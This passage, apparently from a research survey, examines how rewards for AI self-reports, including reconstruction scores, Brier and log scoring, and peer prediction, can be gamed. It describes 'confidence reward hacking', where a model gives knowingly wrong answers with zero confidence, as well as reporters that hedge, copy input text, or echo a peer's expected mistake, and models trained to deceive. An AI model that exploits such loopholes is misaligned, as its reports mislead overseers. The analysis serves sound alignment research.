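Their last step is stronger than it needs to be, because interventions are possible in deployed models too, and they propose one. A researcher would edit a claim in the report about what the activation does, then pass the original and edited reports through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score provides no support for the claim. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and test the claim against the model's behaviour. They also want reports to separate claims that identify an activation from claims about what it does, and to include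 the error rate on checkable claims.

### Changing a single claim

Denamganaï tested the difference between identifying and describing on a released pair for Qwen2.5-7B, using activations from 40 real conversations. The reconstructor served as the judge. For a candidate report $c$, the score was the cosine of the angle between its reconstruction and the original activation:

$$s(c) = \cos\big(g_\psi(c),\,h\big).$$

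This favours the reporter, since the judge is its training partner and has access to the activation, which a human reader would not have.

The original report won all 320 comparisons against reports on other conversations. It won 60.2% of comparisons against versions in which another language model had falsified one claim. In one conversation, the only change was from "trademark" to "copyright". The 60.2% figure comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% interval runs from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

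The angles show why the judge has difficulty. On average, the reconstruction of an original report is about 22 degrees away from the activation. The table lists how much this angle increases after different changes.

| Change to the report | Average increase in error |
|---|---|
| One claim falsified, nearly all words kept | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim kept | 1.78° |
| Replaced by a report on another conversation | 23.86° |

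A harmless change of wording therefore lowered the score about 30 times as much as a false claim did. During training, differences in wording between reports could easily outweigh a difference in accuracy.

A private code does not explain the result. When an outside model completely rewrote the reports, the reconstruction moved by a median of only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's report. Shuffling the original words moved it by 15.2%, so word order mattered more than the reporter's choice of words.

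The experiment has a more serious weakness than its size. Denamganaï assumed that the original reports were true, but such reports contain many false claims. If the edited claim was already false, the comparison was between two falsehoods. Let $t$ be the share of edited claims that were true to begin with. A judge that recognised every change from true to false, and guessed in the other cases, would choose the original with probability

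$$t+\frac{1-t}{2}=\frac{1+t}{2}.$$

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured 24% for details in the reports on Opus 4.6, which makes this 62%. The observed 60.2% is therefore compatible even with a judge that never misses a newly false claim. The angles are stronger evidence for the criticism. If only a quarter of the edits made a true claim false, and the others had no effect, each edit in that quarter would have added about 0.24 degrees, still much less than a light paraphrase adds.

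Denamganaï's test also covers only claims that the conversation can settle. It contains no claims about what the model was planning.

### Training for more than reconstruction

Denamganaï proposes adding a second objective that compares a true report $c_0$ with false alternatives $c_1,\dots,c_K$. A standard form is the hinge loss

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma-s(c_0)+\max_k s(c_k)\big),$$

which falls to zero once the true report scores higher than every alternative by at least the margin $\gamma$. Nobody has yet reported training a pair this way in the work discussed here, and it requires labels for which report is true. For claims about the text, the text supplies them. For claims about internal states, Denamganaï suggests creating the state on purpose, for example by steering the model while leaving the text unchanged.

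Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried several other changes on Qwen3-8B. Mossing also co-wrote the original paper. Their tests give some support to both sides of the dispute. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, it guessed better from reports on its activations than from the text itself. The reports therefore helped the model use some information that it had used poorly when asked directly. That information was still in the text, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

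But more training on reconstruction did not always make the reports more useful. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, but scores declined for identifying a book's period and for naming a plausible method behind an answer to a math problem. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful information with information that helps more with reconstruction.

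The reporter can obtain such information by copying the text. When it received activations from 12 consecutive tokens, its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary reporter. A reconstructor trained on just the last 12 tokens of the text, and no report, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the pair. The pair can therefore get much of a good score without describing the activation, although the extra quotation did not clearly harm its results on the other tests.

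Their improved reporter receives activations from 28 layers instead of one, together with a learned weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. The reconstructor still rebuilds a single layer. After 500 training steps, they trained it for another 50 with an additional reward for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each report with the preceding text and with four continuations sampled from the model, and gave it a score $s$ from 1 to 9. The combined reward was

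$$R_{\text{total}} = R(h,m)+\beta\,\frac{s-5}{4},$$

with $\beta = 0.0213$, chosen so that the accuracy term supplied about half of the variation in the reward. This short final phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate. It also made the reports less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. The complete recipe beat the ordinary one on most tests, but not at estimating a blogger's age or at detecting whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer.

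When the researchers rewarded accuracy throughout training, false claims became rarer because the reports became vaguer. For a passage about an event at a university's Korean language programme, the ordinary reporter invented the names of two universities, while the reporter with constant supervision described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting". Caption models trained only for correctness had similarly left out difficult details. With the short final phase, the vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

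The judge's instructions gave neither credit nor penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them.

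## Should a report match the facts or the evidence?

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a judge that knows the answer scores an agent's stated belief. In its task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups, and the agent may lift one cup at a time before it names the right one. If the agent has lifted cup 1, which hid a green cylinder, and cup 3, which was empty, the red cylinder is equally likely to be under cup 2 or cup 4.

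Suppose the judge scores a report by the fraction of the cups it names that hold the cylinder. The report "cup 2 or cup 4" always scores 0.5. The report "cup 4" scores 1 if the cylinder is there and 0 otherwise, so a lucky guess scores twice as much as the report that the evidence justifies. When the two cups are equally likely, both reports average 0.5 over many rounds, and training does not favour the justified one. If the evidence favoured cup 4 by 60% to 40%, the guess would average 0.6 and training would favour it.

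The definitions of truthful and honest reports also allow the guess. "Cup 4" is truthful whenever the guess happens to be right, and honest because no other cup is more probable in the agent's model. A report that matches the evidence has to convey what the observations leave open. An honest report can also contradict the evidence, as when an agent mistakes the green cylinder for a red one and reports "cup 1".

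### Scoring stated probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest when the reporter states the actual probability.

Let $p$ be the probability, in the reporter's model, that a mug of coffee is hot, and let $q$ be the probability it states. The outcome $a$ is 1 if the coffee is hot and 0 if it isn't. The Brier score, the best-known proper rule for this purpose, is the squared difference $(q-a)^2$. Its expected value is

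$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q=p$. With a belief of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5, and 0.30 for stating 1.

The square is essential. If the penalty were the plain difference $|q-a|$, its expected value would be $0.7-0.4q$, which is 0.42 for a report of 0.7 but only 0.30 for a report of 1. The rule would therefore train the reporter to exaggerate.

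The Brier score adds up the squared differences for all four cups. The table compares this score with the share of correct cups, assuming that a report gives equal probability to every cup it names.

| Report | Share correct: under cup 4 / under cup 2 | Average share | Brier penalty: under cup 4 / under cup 2 | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cup 2 or cup 4" | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 |
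| "Any of the four" | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Cup 4" | 1 / 0 | 0.5 | 0 / 2 | 1 |

If a scorer with access to the correct answer uses a proper scoring rule, justified reports will score higher on average than guesses, even though a guess scores higher in the rounds where it happens to be right.

This gives the reporter an incentive to state its own probabilities. It doesn't ensure that those probabilities are good, although better information lowers the penalty. An agent that lifts one more cup can locate the cylinder and reduce its expected penalty to zero.

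The method also needs an outcome that somebody eventually observes. Whoever drinks the coffee can settle whether it was hot, but a claim that nobody checks has no $a$ to put in the formula. If a person's verdict replaces the outcome, the best $q$ is the probability that this person will agree with the claim.

### Reinforcement learning with a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to give an answer together with its confidence $q$. With $a=1$ for a correct answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

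$$R=a-(q-a)^2.$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting confidence $q=p$, which gives $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

The first term is necessary for this because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model that is 70% sure expects to lose 0.21 but can avoid any loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong with zero confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and proves that the Brier term is safe only up to a weight of 1. At a weight of 2, the expected reward becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt at a hard question.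 The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit, and adding it to a reward of 1 for correct answers leaves the same loophole. Tan and colleagues report that models exploit such loopholes on practical datasets.

Damani and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on two paragraphs of text. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked evidence. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence.

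| Reward in training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six other tests: accuracy | Six other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correct answers and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But a model that was right about 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer would also have a calibration error near zero, and its Brier score would be $0.62\times0.38\approx0.24$. The trained model scored 0.21, so it was only somewhat better than that model at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. On unfamiliar tests, it was still overconfident and sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another.

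A single answer with a confidence can't express "cup 2 or cup 4". In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. In the cups task, naming both cups with a confidence of 0.5 each would earn 0.75 whichever cup is right. Naming both with a confidence of 1 for cup 4 and 0 for cup 2 would earn 1 if cup 4 is right and 0 if cup 2 is, for an average of 0.5.

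For a patient with a fever who coughs up blood, for example, the model listed tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On this medical test, sets of three diagnoses from the model trained to list alternatives covered more correct ones than three separate attempts by a model trained on single answers (0.77 against 0.65). But the model trained to list alternatives was less accurate on a single diagnosis (43% against 55%), so someone who wants only the best guess may be worse off with a reporter trained this way.

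The reporter in the grid room had an output probability for each of its two sentences, and a reward of 1 or 0 pushes the more successful sentence towards 100%. *SanSi* (2026) describes a simple change for models that choose among fixed options. The reward for the chosen option $k$ has the probability $p_k$ that the model gave it subtracted. If $d_k$ is the probability that option $k$ is correct, the average update is

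$$\sum_k p_k(d_k-p_k)\nabla\log p_k=-\nabla\,\tfrac12\sum_k(p_k-d_k)^2,$$

which follows half the Brier score. If a picture made "close" 70% likely, the output would settle at 0.7 instead of 1, although the listener would benefit only if it received the number and not a randomly drawn sentence. In three runs, the calibration error averaged 0.076 with this reward and 0.093 with supervised training, at nearly the same accuracy.

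The Brier term isn't always needed. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined it with rewards based on coverage, meaning how many questions a model can answer within a given error tolerance. Removing the Brier term made little difference or even helped. But the coverage rewards also depend on stated confidence, so this doesn't show that confidence can be left out of the reward.

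### Computing what the evidence allows

All these rewards wait for the correct answer and average out luck over many attempts. A simulator that knows the rules of a task can remove the luck. Sin and colleagues start with every possible hidden state $\theta$ and its prior probability $p_0(\theta)$. If $\ell(\theta)$ is the probability of everything the agent has observed, given its actions and the state $\theta$, Bayes' rule gives

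$$b(\theta)=\frac{p_0(\theta)\,\ell(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}p_0(\theta')\,\ell(\theta')}.$$

The result $b$ is the exact posterior, the probabilities that the evidence supports. In these tasks each observation is either possible or impossible in a given state, so the update removes the states that the observation rules out. After two lifts, cups 2 and 4 remain.

In a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs, the agent writes a belief line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4" before each action. A teacher program uses the exact posterior to look ahead and assigns a probability to every possible action. The agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the action it takes. In the cups task, lifting cup 2 earns about 0 and answering "cup 4" earns −7.42, whether or not the cylinder is under cup 4. One unnecessary lift lowers the reward only slightly, so the reward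 mainly discourages early answers. As in GRPO, training compares several samples with one another, in this case turns from the same situation.

The researchers trained three vision-language models, two with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They tested the models on new games from the training tasks (HiddenGames), on puzzles that show a large picture through a small movable window (Pro-Worlds), and on searches and inspections in simulated kitchens (RoboQuest). Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, from an average of 25.6% to 42.7%. Rewarding only the final answer lowered accuracy by 1 point with one standard learning method and by 5 points with another.

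The next table shows the share of episodes in which the agent answered with sufficient evidence. On the first two benchmarks, evidence was sufficient if the leading answer had a posterior probability of at least 95%. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so evidence was sufficient there if the agent had met every evidence requirement of the task.

| Training | HiddenGames | Pro-Worlds | RoboQuest |
|---|---|---|---|
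| None | 8% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Final answer, plus a judge that knows the hidden state | 20% | 3% | 57% |
| Exact posterior | 51% | 12% | 74% |

In the middle row, the judge scored the agent's stated beliefs, but the decision to stop and answer earned reward only from the final outcome. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, so the gap between the last two rows doesn't isolate the effect of scoring against evidence instead of facts.

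### Better decisions without better beliefs

The agent learned to act consistently with the belief line even though the reward did not depend on it. When the evidence was insufficient and the belief line named several possible answers, the untrained models answered anyway on 3 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and benchmark. After training, they did so on 0.1 to 2.2%.

The belief lines did not consistently improve. The table shows the share of turns, before and after training, on which the line named exactly the answers the evidence still allowed. For RoboQuest, language models judged the lines by a looser standard.

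| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 47.8% → 60.3% | 46.8% → 41.0% | 48.4% → 45.5% |
| Pro-Worlds | 82.4% → 75.0% | 77.1% → 69.3% | 75.7% → 70.8% |
| RoboQuest | 83.8% → 84.2% | 72.0% → 77.9% | 73.7% → 85.9% |

Even the large improvement for Qwen3.5-4B on HiddenGames came from formatting, since the share of lines the researchers' program couldn't parse fell from 29.5% to 1.3%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the trained agents because they continue into later, harder situations that the untrained ones rarely reach. In situations both reached, the trained agents were less likely to settle on a single answer too early, but when they named one, it was no more likely to be correct.

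The gain in accuracy came from waiting for more evidence before answering. On HiddenGames, Sin and colleagues divide the 18.1-point improvement into a 26.7-point gain from answering with more evidence and an 8.5-point loss from worse answers at the same level of evidence (figures are rounded). In the tasks with objects on a table, the trained agents sometimes answered wrongly even though their observations were enough to determine the answer. In 85 to 97% of these cases, the agent had ruled out the true answer in its belief line.

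Better task results therefore don't show that the reports have improved. The listener may have learned to take stated doubt seriously while the reports stayed as inaccurate as before. This can happen when the listener is trained alongside the reporter, but not when it is frozen, like the Planner in the grid room. In Sin and colleagues' agent, as in *VAGEN*, the model that acts also receives the observations, so a false line does less harm than it would to a separate listener.

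### Rewarding the belief itself

Sin and colleagues also tried a variant that scored the belief line against the posterior. They treated the line as giving equal probability to every answer it names and applied the logarithmic score, with a floor of −50 for excluding the truth. If 3 of 16 answers remain possible, a line that names exactly those three gets $-\ln 3\approx-1.10$, and a line that names all sixteen gets $-\ln 16\approx-2.77$. The second line is useless but scores far above the floor, so the logarithmic score alone would train the agent to hedge. They therefore added a penalty for naming answers that the evidence had ruled out, which comes to −40.6 for the line that names all sixteen. They gave most of the weight to another score, for whether the line implied the right next action.

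With Qwen3-VL-4B and the same amount of training data, scoring the line as well as the action raised the share of exact lines from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. But accuracy hardly changed on HiddenGames, and fell by about 2 points on Pro-Worlds (to 21.7%) and about 10 points on RoboQuest (to 45.8%). The agent had begun to answer almost every time its line named a single cup or object. On HiddenGames, when the line named only one but the evidence still allowed several, the agent answered 95% of the time, compared with 44% when only the action was scored.

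Sin and colleagues count this variant as a failure because it didn't raise accuracy. It looks more promising for a reporter whose text goes to somebody else, since scoring the line made the line more exact and scoring only the action did not. But the evidence is mixed. The 8-billion-parameter model's lines also became more exact than with the action reward alone, while Qwen3.5-4B's became less exact on HiddenGames (53% against 60%).

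### Claims checked against the hidden state

Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-BRACE*, trained a reporter and a listener together in text adventure games. The reporter writes short claims about the game, each with a certainty word from "confirmed" through "possible" to "unknown". The listener chooses the next action from the goal, these claims and the latest observation, without the earlier history. A language model acting as judge compares each claim with the true hidden state, and this part of the reporter's reward is

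$$r=\frac{N_{\text{correct}}+0.5\,N_{\text{partial}}}{N_{\text{correct}}+N_{\text{partial}}+N_{\text{incorrect}}}.$$

A claim is partially correct if the fact is true but the certainty word is wrong. It is hard to judge the certainty word from the hidden state, which doesn't record how much evidence the reporter had. If the judge treats any doubt about a true fact as an error, "the key is possibly in the chest" earns 0.5 when the key is there, while "the key is confirmed to be in the chest" earns 1. Both may earn nothing when the key is elsewhere, in which case the reporter never loses reward by claiming certainty.

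Another part of the reward partly offsets this by favoring reporters that use each certainty word equally often. But that isn't calibration either, because a reporter that had observed everything relevant would lose this reward by correctly marking every claim "confirmed".

With a 4-billion-parameter model, the system completed 79.3% of the games on average, against 74.0% for a model trained to act directly from the full history. When Singh and colleagues removed the two rewards that relied on the judge, the average fell to 75.3%, although success in the cooking game rose from 69% to 82%.

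The evidence on calibration is weaker. Over an episode, the Brier score of the claims improved from 0.40 to 0.28. That is still worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% for every claim would score, though Singh and colleagues describe 0.28 as below this baseline, which they call random guessing. Part of the problem is that they counted "unknown" as a probability of zero, when the word ordinarily means a lack of evidence. Early in the episodes, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true. Claims marked "confirmed" were more reliable, with at least 95% of them true according to the judge.

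### When nobody knows the rules

The exact posterior would avoid the judge's difficulty, because it depends on the same observations as the reporter's claims. But computing it requires a simulator that specifies the initial probability of each hidden state and the probability of each observation in each state. Such a simulator is feasible for cups, and even for a small Minesweeper board with almost two million possible arrangements of mines. For the coffee in a real kitchen, someone would have to know how often a mug left on the counter is still warm and how often warm coffee visibly steams.

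However, agents need the posterior only during training. Their accuracy rose by 14 to 33 points in RoboQuest, which provided no posterior. But they mainly carried over the habit of collecting more evidence before answering, and RoboQuest is itself a simulation.

The belief line is also too coarse for many reports. It can list cups 2 and 4 as possible, but it can't express that cup 4 is twice as likely as cup 2. A stated probability could, but scoring it requires a posterior or an observed outcome. Where neither exists, one option is to compare the reporter with other reporters.

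## Can reporters check one another?

Suppose two reporters say how hot a mug of coffee is, but nobody will drink the coffee or measure its temperature. A scorer can't find out which reporter was right, so it can only compare their reports with each other.

In the following example, two reporters each have their own sensor and must report whether it reads hot or cold. The figures are invented. Mugs in this kitchen are hot 90% of the time, and each sensor is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the other.

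### Why agreement is not enough

The obvious reward is 1 if the two reports match and 0 if they don't. Both reporters can then get the full reward by outputting "hot" for every mug.

The reward also fails when the second reporter is honest. If the first sensor reads cold, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the mug is nevertheless hot as

$$\frac{0.9\times0.2}{0.9\times0.2+0.1\times0.8}\approx0.692.$$

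The second sensor will therefore read hot with probability $0.692\times0.8+0.308\times0.2\approx0.615$. Reporting "hot" gets an average reward of 0.615 and reporting "cold" gets 0.385, so training discourages the reporter from reporting a cold reading.

If both sensors read cold, the mug is cold with probability 64%, but a listener who receives "hot" twice cannot work that out. Each "hot" can still be defended as a best guess, because after a single cold reading the mug is more likely to be hot than cold.

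Rewarding agreement can even penalise a reporter's best guess about the truth. In an example from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), half of all products are good. Buyers have a good experience with 85% of good products and 45% of bad ones. After a bad experience, the product is 79% likely to be bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A buyer who earns points for matching the next review should therefore write a positive one.

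### Scoring a report by what it predicts

Miller and colleagues proposed a different reward, called peer prediction, and published it in a journal in 2005. The scorer treats the first report as honest and computes how likely the second reporter is to report each reading. It then applies a proper scoring rule to this forecast, with the second report as the outcome. With the logarithmic rule, the first reporter's reward is

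$$R(m_1,m_2)=\ln \Pr(m_2\mid o_1=m_1),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two reports and $o_1$ is the first sensor's reading. The table shows the average rewards when the first sensor reads cold and the second reporter is honest.

| First report | Forecast that the second report is "hot" | Reward for agreement | Peer-prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cold" (true to the reading) | 0.615 | 0.385 | −0.67 |
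| "hot" (false) | 0.784 | 0.615 | −0.74 |

The false report matches the second report more often, but it makes the scorer's forecast too confident. The honest report also scores higher after a hot reading, at −0.52 compared with −0.59 for the false report.

Miller and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, so a reporter whose peers are honest loses reward on average by deviating. They assume that everyone has the same prior probabilities and that the scorer knows these priors and the observations' error rates. Given the facts, the reporters' observations must be independent and follow the same distribution. Different observations must also lead to different forecasts of the peer's report. This last condition fails if the scorer compares a report with something unrelated to the reporter's observation, and *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that a constant report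 then does at least as well as an honest one.

The scorer calculates its forecast by assuming that the sensors' errors are independent. If the errors were correlated and the scorer knew by how much, it could correct the forecast, and honest reporting could remain an equilibrium. But two sensors near a hot oven might both read hot when the mug is cold, and both reporters would honestly pass on the wrong reading. Peer prediction rewards reporters for being honest about their sensors' readings, which are evidence about the mug only to the extent that the sensors don't fail together.

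### Equilibria with no information

Honest reporting is seldom the only equilibrium. If the second reporter outputs "hot" for every mug, the first does best to do the same. The reports in this equilibrium are useless, but each reporter scores $\ln 0.784\approx-0.24$ per mug, which is higher than the average of −0.56 when both are honest.

*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) classifies all the equilibria for two possible readings and shows that a slight modification can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium. Later mechanisms use many tasks at once. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, count how often each pair of reports occurs and base the reward on the determinant of the resulting table. For 100 mugs and two honest reporters, the expected counts give

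$$\det\begin{pmatrix}58&16\\16&10\end{pmatrix}=58\times10-16\times16=324.$$

The rows stand for the first reporter's answers, "hot" and "cold", and the columns stand for the second reporter's. If the first reporter always outputs "hot", the second row contains only zeros, so the determinant is 0.

Chen and colleagues multiply the determinants from two separate batches of tasks to avoid negative rewards. Under their assumptions, honest reporting maximises the expected reward whatever the other reporters do. But a reporter that swaps "hot" and "cold" throughout changes the sign of both determinants, which leaves their product the same. As in a signalling game, the reward is the same whether the words have their ordinary meanings or swapped ones, so the reporter has to start with the ordinary meanings.

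Training also may not reach an honest equilibrium, even if one exists. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that agents converge to honest reports under one multi-task mechanism, but only for learning algorithms that depend on accumulated rewards and meet a further condition.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The original form of peer prediction requires the scorer to know how often mugs are hot and how often sensors fail. The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, does not require this knowledge. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many of the others will give each answer. According to MIT's page *bayesian truth serum*, these predictions reveal what people know about other people's knowledge.

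Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share of respondents who give answer $k$, and $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. A respondent who answers $k$ and predicts the shares $y_j$ earns

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar{x}_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive weight. The first term rewards answers that are more common than predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when they match the actual shares.

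Imagine a very large number of reporters, each with its own sensor on the same mug. Those with a cold reading predict that 38% of the others will answer "cold", and those with a hot reading predict 22%. If they all answer honestly, the first term has the following values.

| Mug | Share answering "cold" | Predicted share (geometric mean) | Reward for "cold" | Reward for "hot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
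| cold | 80% | 34% | 0.85 | −1.17 |
| hot | 20% | 24% | −0.19 | 0.07 |

Given a cold reading, either row could apply, but the second is more likely, at 69%. On average, a reporter with that reading scores 0.13 for answering "cold" and −0.31 for answering "hot". "Cold" is probably the minority answer, but its average score is positive because it is far more common than predicted if the mug is cold and only slightly less common than predicted if the mug is hot.

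The guarantee is again only that truthful reporting is one equilibrium among others. It assumes a very large group whose members share a common prior and whose answers are independent given the facts. Researchers have since designed versions for small groups.

### Language models as peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to free-form answers, where nobody can list the possible reports and their probabilities. A small language model, called the expert, supplies the probabilities instead. If $A_s$ is the answer they want to score and $A_t$ another model's answer to the same question, the score is

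$$\log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{expert}}(A_t\mid A_s)-\log \Pr\nolimits_{\text{expert}}(A_t).$$

An answer scores well if it helps the expert predict what the other model wrote. If every model always gave the same stock answer and the expert expected it, the score would be zero.

For training, the researchers used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, and an expert with only 135 million parameters. The questions came from a pool of 37,079 in mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and the researchers set the correct answers aside. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the high-scoring ones to the low-scoring ones. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using direct ratings from a judge with 7 billion parameters.

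The result shows that training with the score can restore truthful answers that a model was recently able to give. It is weaker evidence that the score can make an ordinary model more truthful, since the same training had little effect on a Llama model that nobody had trained to deceive.

The choice of expert also matters. Qiu and colleagues measured how closely three kinds of score correlated with the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

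| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Consistency between answers | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

They explain that a weak expert depends more on the other answer, so a deceptive answer does more damage to its predictions. They also point out that correlations with a yes-or-no variable tend to be low, but that doesn't explain a negative one. With the largest expert, the reward would on average have favoured wrong answers. When they averaged the scores by subject, the correlation was 0.80 for mathematics, close to zero for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. The result for general knowledge is a bad sign, because a reporter's task seems closer to recalling facts than to mathematics.

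Chen and colleagues use several models to judge whether another model's answer is correct. The judges earn the determinant reward, and their majority verdict goes back to the model that wrote the answer. The method adjusts the models' output probabilities without fine-tuning. The paper reports accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods on tests such as MMLU. But the adjustments are supposed to stay close to a reference strategy, such as a truthful one. The answering model is also rewarded simply for agreeing with the majority.

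*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters answer a mathematics question in turn, each with access to the earlier answers. The last answer serves as the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three tests, with no correct answers supplied during training.

It is less clear that the peer-prediction score caused the gains. Each of the first two models trains on its own answer, with a larger weight if that answer does *not* help predict the reference. Feng and colleagues intend this weighting to correct misaligned answers, but the loss in the paper makes a model more likely to repeat them. The last model trains on the reference itself, and since the order changes at random, every model is sometimes last. Training on the reference could alone explain some of the improvement.

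The models in these three systems answered or judged written questions, and all of them received the same text. None of the systems trained a model to report observations.

### When the peers make the same mistake

Models with similar training may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Replacing weak peers with strong ones may therefore not help.

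Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have little in common. But a reporter rewarded for agreement would learn the error whatever its cause.

Correlation also limits how much can be gained from more peers. If $n$ reporters have errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

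independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models acting as judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. For forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77, so that three models are worth about 1.2. Forecasting may exaggerate the problem, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

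Peer prediction can still reward a reporter for repeating its peer's error. Suppose a reporter can distinguish glare from steam in a photo of a cold mug, but can also predict with 95% confidence that its peer will mistake the glare for steam and report "hot". With the forecasts from the sensor example, the false report "hot" scores −0.31 on average and the true report "cold" scores −0.51. Miller and colleagues recognised this problem in employees who report what they expect the boss to think. A reporter trained on human verdicts can learn to copy human errors for the same reason.

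They suggest asking for the additional information separately. An economist on a review panel, for example, could rate a proposal once from an economist's perspective and once from a computer scientist's. This works only if the scorer can anticipate which other information helps predict the peer's report.

Another reply is to choose peers that make different mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs of models on difficult science questions. Among pairings of answers with at least one wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%, depending on the pair of models. Qiu and colleagues also found that small experts still worked well with models from different families and with groups split equally between honest and deceptive models. However, those deceptive models were instructed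 to deceive, which differs from a whole group sincerely misreading a chart. In another test with four copies of one model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive copies earned more than the honest ones once they made up half the group.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose the voting method before applying it to new data, and Qiu and colleagues recommend using them to choose the expert. This requires some ground truth, though much less than scoring every report would. The examples must resemble the new cases, since a team that checked its reporters only on mugs would not discover that all of them misread clocks.

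Reporters of observations are better able to check one another than models answering exam questions, because engineers can give each reporter different observations. A second camera at another angle may not show the glare. But if both reporters use the same vision model, and it can't read clocks, they will report the same wrong time even with different cameras.

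## What does a reporter learn from a judge who cannot see the scene?

When reporters can't correct one another, developers usually rely on human judgement instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to tune chat models, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to score well with the reward model. If the judges see only part of what happened, the reward measures how good the result looks to them.

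### Judging from a log

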